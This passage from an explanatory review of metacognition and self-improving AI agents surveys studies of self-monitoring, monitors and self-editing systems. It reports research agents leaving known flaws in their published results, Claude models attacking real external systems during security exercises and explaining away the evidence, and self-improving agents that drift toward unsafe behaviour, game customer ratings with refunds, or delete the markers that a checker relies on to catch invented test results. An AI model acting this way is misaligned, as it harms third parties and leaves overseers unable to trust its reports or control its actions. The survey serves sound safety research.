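Another check read back the text after the agent typed it into a field and compared it with what the agent had meant to type. It found 14 mismatches in 387 comparisons, and the agent then entered the text correctly in only two of those cases. This is a small but direct measure of how often detection led to repair. A later version of Minitap succeeded in 98.0% of runs on all 116 tasks in the benchmark. Among other changes, its final check is based on screens and logs from the phone, and the agent's own statements do not count as proof. The researchers did not repeat the removal tests on that version.

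Without such tests, a study can easily overstate a monitor's effect. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) reports that a monitor that hands difficult tasks to a person raised an agent's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%. But the monitor intervened in only 3 of 517 runs, which could account for at most 0.6 percentage points of the 7.8-point gain. The unmonitored runs also lasted about 10 microseconds each, far too short for a call to a language model.

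### Flaws that research agents recorded and left in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through whole research projects, from a hypothesis to a written report and the agent's own review of it. Eight combinations of a model and its control software each attempted 100 tasks based on published science. An automated judge read the code, data and logs as well as the reports, and sorted the failures into 45 types.

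The most common failure was to identify a critical flaw in the work and then report the conclusion unchanged, which happened in 82.5% of the 800 runs. One agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", and it could have retrained the network with little compute, but it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

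Another agent's score was an average over six problems. The agent correctly identified the problem that was lowering the average, which had a score of −12.1, and made one unsuccessful attempt to improve it. It then turned to a problem on which it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1.0.

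Fei and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the models and that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check and revise their results and question their methods. They inferred this cause from the pattern of failures and did not measure it, which would have required adding or removing some form of self-monitoring and comparing the results.

Fei and colleagues blame the models mainly because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and control software. But six of the eight used the same control software, no model ran under more than one kind, and every run went through the same stages, ending with the self-review. The shared procedure could therefore explain much of the pattern. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing required the agent to revise its report after the review. They suggest that software could refuse a report until the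 agent corrected either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

The 82.5% is the share of runs with at least one recorded flaw left in place, so an agent that repaired nine flaws and ignored a tenth counts the same as one that repaired none. Human experts found these failures harder to label than, say, a report that contradicted the code, and Fei and colleagues treat the labels as less certain. Some agents may also have stopped before making a repair because of limits on time and computing.

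Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest that models lack the ability to notice and act on their own failures because their training data rarely show it. People mostly write down what they concluded, and much less often how they realised they were going wrong and changed course. They support this argument with examples but have not tested it by training a model on the missing data.

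They do offer a numerical sign that models recover poorly. For each model, they compare the length of task it completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute, the chance of success after time *t* is e^(−λt), and the ratio of the two lengths is

ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.32.

A lower ratio means the risk falls as the task goes on, as it might for someone who recovers from mistakes. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved mainly by making fewer errors at each step. The ratio is an imperfect measure of recovery, because it would also be low if each person could do some kinds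 of task at almost any length and others hardly at all.

### Models that discounted evidence about their surroundings

In 2026 a similar gap appeared in four incidents disclosed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. This was an unannounced change of the kind that SAIL-ON tested, and it meant that behaviour acceptable in a simulation caused real harm.

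The company first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026 because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It instead described two faults: biased interpretation of evidence and reckless pursuit of the task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way at only about 1% of its steps. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

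The copies had not seen the instruction that described a simulation. That instruction was a good reason to start out sceptical that the system was real, but scepticism should give way as evidence accumulates. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation. After seven independent pieces, the odds slightly favour a real system, and after ten they favour it by about 10 to 1. The pieces here were not fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could have produced many of them, but the model met such evidence over hundreds of steps and never systematically tested whether the system was real.

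The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When it had acknowledged some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. An explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from carrying out its original plan, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

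A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model's reports about itself were unreliable too. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Interpretability tools gave weak evidence that some of its statements expressed more confidence than its internal activity reflected.

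In one of the two other incidents that the company examined closely, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the other, an unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, later recognised its mistake and stopped. This correction resembled a metacognitive loop, but the model carried on in most replays from the same incident.

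These replays are limited because other language models graded most of the answers, and each replay starts from a history that already contains the model's earlier misconduct. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in that test.

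The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. Its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, some of them against real people. The institute knew of no harm caused by these actions. It was unclear how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

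Anthropic's replays are evidence against the idea that a system will stop being brittle once it has accurate information about its situation and conduct. Mythos 5 could produce that information when asked, but its actions often did not depend on it. The simplest monitor in the Maryland group's grid experiment was far cruder, but its alarm always erased the learner's table, and the learner could not prevent this. In a language model, a warning is usually just more text, and the rest of the input can outweigh it.

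A separate monitor can restore the fixed link between an alarm and a response, provided that it doesn't rely on the model's account of what is happening. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught such behaviour reliably in the company's tests.

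## Whether systems that improve themselves become less brittle, 2024 to 2026

A self-improving system makes lasting changes to its stored notes, its model's weights, its code, or the procedure it uses to make these changes. By contrast, a monitor that blocks a harmful action leaves the model unchanged, so the model may attempt the same action in its next task.

A system that improves itself can score higher without becoming less brittle. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, but only 30% after a website it uses changes its layout. After improving itself, it completes 60% on the old layout and 40% on the new one. Both scores are higher, but the layout change now lowers its score by 20 points instead of 10. Researchers need all four scores to tell whether brittleness has changed. To measure perturbation tolerance, they must also let the improved agent continue after the change and time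 its recovery.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a test with some of these features. An agent gets five opportunities to update its notes or skills. The researchers copy whatever it has stored before the first opportunity and after each one, and test each copy on unfamiliar tasks. They also check whether the agent adapts when a rule stops working. Most tests of self-improvement are simpler.

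### Notes written from past failures

Notes are the easiest thing for a self-improving system to change. After a task, a language model receives a record of what it did and the result, and writes a short lesson. Software stores the lesson and adds it to the model's input when a similar task comes up, without changing the model's weights.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces notes from a program that was learning to predict which papers a conference would accept. Version 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted too few papers. Version 64 was better balanced and 61% accurate. Version 66 fell to 52% accuracy and accepted 94% of papers, which the program attributed to an overcorrection in version 65. In its next note, the program recorded that it had fixed the problem by stating clear grounds for rejection, and it set a target of 62% to 64% accuracy. In Anderson and Perlis's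 terms, this target is an expectation that the program wrote for itself.

Such lessons help only while they remain true. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) changed the tools and data formats in simulated shopping and airline-booking services. With memory methods designed for unchanging settings, agents often used fewer tools but also completed a smaller share of their tasks. For example, an agent with notes on the old booking form might not look closely at the new one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) treats recovery from obsolete skills as part of what makes a web agent's learning useful.

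More detailed notes do not always help agents. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents with a growing catalogue of tools. Agents given raw records of earlier attempts passed 33.0% of the tasks, but those also given information about the tools passed 30.3%. Turning the records into structured lessons worked better than replaying them.

Another remedy is to keep a history of updates instead of overwriting old notes. An agent could then record that a traveller used to want aisle seats and now wants windows. *EvoArena* (2026) tested this on command-line tasks, software projects and user preferences that changed over time. Keeping the history improved results by an average of 2.6% on single steps and 3.7% on whole chains of linked changes. The gain on command-line chains was 6.1%, but agents without the history completed only 21.5% of those chains. This is direct evidence that better notes help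 after a change, though the gains are small.

### Updating the weights

A model can also train on its own work. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, describe an early method called STaR. A model attempts problems whose answers people have supplied, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the cycle repeats. When the model fails a problem, it can receive the answer as a hint and write reasoning that leads to it. The method depends on the supplied answers, so it can't respond to a change until someone provides new ones.

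Updating a network at test time, while it is in use, can avoid that delay. Suppose an image classifier rescales every photograph using the average brightness of its training images. That average is wrong for photographs taken at night, so software replaces it with the average of the last hundred photographs. The software may also adjust the weights to make the network's predictions on those photographs more confident, and neither step needs correct labels.

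Both can also do harm. If the network labels most night-time camels as cows, making it more confident strengthens the mistake. If the last hundred photographs are bright because they all show sand, rescaling removes useful information. If the right answers have changed, as in concept shift, unlabelled photographs contain no sign of it.

Reinforcement learners receive rewards that can guide their updates, but misleading rewards can ruin a working policy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, built a learner that slows down when its predictions become erratic:

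1. After each batch of experience, it measures how widely its prediction errors vary.
2. If they vary less than their recent average, it raises a "trust" score by 0.02. Otherwise it lowers the score by 0.05. Trust stays between 0 and 1.
3. It scales its learning rate according to trust, so low trust means smaller changes to the weights.

Trust therefore rises over time only if the errors are steadier than usual in more than five of every seven updates.

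The researchers trained versions of the learner to control a simulated running robot. Half of the rewards had a random number between −10 and 10 added to them. Each version had five runs:

| Version | Average final return | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| No trust score | −6.3 | 4 |
| Another automatic way of adjusting the learning rate | 29.5 | 2 |
| Trust can fall but not rise | −43.9 | 3 |
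| Trust rises and falls at the same speed | 29.6 | 2 |
| Trust falls quickly and rises slowly | 61.6 | 1 |

The full version did best, but it had only one fewer collapse in five runs than its two nearest rivals. In a separate comparison under steady noise, a learner without the trust mechanism did better than one with it, averaging a return of 127.4 against 88.5 and collapsing once rather than twice. When the share of corrupted rewards grew from 20% to 60% during training, the mechanism reduced collapses from two to one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

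The researchers argue that trust must fall faster than it rises, because otherwise it gets stuck at a low level. But the version with equal speeds gains more trust from each good signal and loses less from each bad one, so given the same signals, its trust is never lower than in the version where trust falls faster.

Slowing down when prediction errors become erratic can be a mistake, because errors also become erratic when the world changes, and then a learner needs to learn faster. The monitors in the 2006 grid experiment responded to surprises by exploring more or starting again. To choose between slowing down and responses like these, a learner has to distinguish noise from change, and it can't do that only by measuring how much its errors vary.

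### Agents that edit their own code

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stay fixed, and repeats these steps:

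1. It picks an agent from an archive. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. The strongest may attempt further tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

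Keeping weaker versions was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. One successful change let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. Another had it try a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in open-source Python projects. The original had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, another run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers then tried the finished agents under different conditions:

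| Test | Original agent | Self-edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used during editing | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after editing for SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after editing for Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The self-edited agents did better in every row, so they had not merely adapted to one set of tasks. The agent edited for SWE-bench achieved 89% of the Polyglot agent's gain on Polyglot, while the agent edited for Polyglot achieved only 15% of the SWE-bench agent's gain on SWE-bench.

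The change to o3-mini shows why measuring brittleness requires all four numbers. The original agent gained 3 points with the new model, while the self-edited agent lost 17. The self-edited agent still scored higher, and its higher starting score left more room for a drop, but its performance depended more on which model it used. None of these tests measured recovery, because the agents did not edit themselves again after the change.

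The archive might help the system recover, much as the map of gaits helped the six-legged robot. If a new model suited an older version better, the system could return to that version. Later systems search differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while it works on a task. In principle, editing tools during a task lets an agent respond to a change as soon as it meets one.

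### A robot that repairs its program

In *META-Robot*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested self-repair on altered tasks. A language model divides a task into steps, writes a program for them, and specifies a condition that should hold after each action. When a robot picks up a towel, the conditions might be that the gripper has made contact with the towel and that the towel has risen.

If a condition is false, the model revises the code for that action and tries again, up to a limit. If the whole task fails, it reads the record of which conditions held, revises the program or its checks, and reruns the task. It saves successful repairs as skills, with the conditions for checking them. This closely follows the metacognitive loop, except that the model writes its own expectations.

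The researchers used a collection of simulated tasks in which either the positions of objects or the task itself had changed. They also ran the system without its conditions:

| Tasks and change | Without conditions | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, new positions | 91.0% | 99.6% |
| Objects, new task | 85.0% | 99.0% |
| Goals, new positions | 69.0% | 85.8% |
| Goals, new task | 56.0% | 69.8% |
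| Spatial relations, new positions | 72.0% | 89.3% |
| Spatial relations, new task | 76.0% | 95.8% |

The conditions added about 15 points on average, although the full system's score for spatial relations with new positions covers only eight tasks. This is some of the best evidence for the metacognitive loop, because the researchers removed the expectations and measured the effect on altered tasks. Without scores on the unaltered tasks, however, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from tolerance of change and how much from general competence. The robot could also rerun failed tasks, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible after a real robot drops a glass.

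When the system attempted longer tasks with all its saved skills and no further repairs, it completed 37.0% of one set and 8.2% of another. With a random half of its skills, it completed 31.8% and 21.2%. More skills did not always help, though a different random half might have given a different result.

A condition is also useful only if the robot can observe whether the condition is met. On real hardware, the robot never managed to fold a thin towel using vision alone. It succeeded in five of eight attempts when it could also sense the load on its joints, which showed when the gripper had touched the table.

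### Changing the procedure for making changes

A fixed procedure in the Darwin Gödel Machine, written by people, turns each agent's test results into instructions for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. Each hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. Anderson and Perlis had considered training the overseer in their design but left it for later.

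The researchers ran several versions for 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference would accept and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores come from tests that the programs had not seen:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its coding procedure | 0.0 | 0.0 |
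| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent whose editing procedure stays fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The initial score of zero is misleading because the original program's answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. The full hyperagent's lead over the version people had adapted was also not statistically significant.

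The clearest difference appeared when the researchers gave programs from these runs a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. All scored at or near zero at first. After 50 rounds with the editing procedure held fixed, the hyperagents reached 0.630, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine programs stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the hyperagents' editing procedure gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 0.100. The editing procedure had therefore improved in ways that were not specific to the old tasks. Among other changes, it had started keeping notes and tracking its scores.

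This comes close to a test of perturbation tolerance, because the programs faced a new situation and had to improve until they scored well. The experienced hyperagents' advantage was mainly speed. When the editing procedure could continue to change, they reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The system also improved much less from a strong starting point, raising the accuracy of an existing human-designed grader from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

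### Whose metacognition?

Liu and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that lasting self-improvement needs this kind of control over learning. They divide metacognition into knowing one's abilities and the ways one can learn, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the learning worked. They call it *extrinsic* if designers fix these decisions in advance and *intrinsic* if the agent makes them as it learns. STaR is mostly extrinsic, because people choose the problems and the training method. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses which skills to practise but always learns them the same way.

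They expect extrinsic methods to fail in two situations. A method that suits one field may not suit another, since checking final answers works for mathematics but not for learning fine movements. An agent may also outgrow its method. If it learns to solve harder problems faster than it learns to check solutions, its own judgements become a poor guide to further training.

Voyager did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts, which supports their view, though they acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. The *Hyperagents* results support the first prediction more strongly. In that paper, a procedure that people had adapted to particular jobs did those jobs about as well as an editable one, but failed on a new job.

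Kriuk claims more broadly that brittleness results from keeping adaptation outside the system. By his definition, a system is narrow if a person has to change it whenever its circumstances require new behaviour. People notice that accuracy has dropped, collect new data and retrain the system, a slow and fallible process. He argues that a larger model may fail in fewer places but still relies on people to adapt it.

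The two positions differ over a system like the standard learner in the grid experiment. It adapted without human help, so it wasn't narrow in Kriuk's sense, but Liu and van der Schaar would call its learning extrinsic because designers had fixed the method. It still did badly after large changes, which suggests that adapting without human help is not enough to prevent brittleness. Such adaptation isn't always necessary either. The larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested had fixed weights, but it handled blurred and pixelated photographs much better than the smaller ones.

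Kriuk accepts that fixed systems are easier to certify and to combine with other software, because their behaviour does not change after testing. Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent with complete control could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from human values. They favour sharing control, for example by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

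### Failures that self-improvement creates

A system that improves itself to raise a score can damage abilities the score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents stayed safe as they changed their weights, notes, tools and ways of working.

One group of models trained by generating coding tasks and solving them. All became less safe, and the researchers report a decline even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. An agent trained to operate a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites before training, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

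Notes caused more sudden failures. In one simulation, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its behaviour rapidly became unsafe. Refunds were a shortcut to good ratings, just as grass can be a shortcut to recognising cows in photographs. In a separate test, researchers wrote the notes of past experiences themselves. With these notes, models chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed users or businesses in 71.8% of cases on average. Without notes, they never did. Telling the models to treat the notes as references, not rules, reduced the rate to 51.4%.

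The researchers also measured how often agents refused to write harmful code:

| What changed | Before | After self-improvement | After the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The sequence of steps for solving tasks | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The countermeasures were extra instructions to treat the notes as references in the first case and to consider safety when choosing among answers in the second. Each restored only about a quarter of what the agent had lost. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

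Agents that borrowed tools also risked accepting malicious code. When researchers hid such code in popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects. Telling it to check each project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

Training a model on its own output can also erase rare cases. Suppose 1% of a model's answers deal with an unusual disease, and each new version trains on 100 answers from the previous version. The chance that none of them deals with the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next version has no example to learn from, and the loss can become permanent. Ordinary test scores may hardly change, because the disease is rare.

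If original examples are mixed into every round of training, a model can relearn cases it has lost. Developers can also penalise updates that move a model too far from its earlier behaviour. Liu and van der Schaar describe both methods as partial solutions to forgetting, and say it is unclear whether they will work over long periods of self-improvement.

A self-editing system can disable the check on its own work. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a model from inventing the results of software tests it had never run. Their software inserted markers whenever the agent used a tool, and a checker detected invented tool use by searching for those markers in the model's own text. One version of the agent got a perfect score after two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. It still invented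 results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Another version actually reduced the invented results but scored 1.67 out of 2, so choosing the highest score would have favoured the version that removed the markers.

The researchers hid the checker's code from the agents, having found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the records the checker relied on. Both the checker and those records must be kept outside the code the agent can change.
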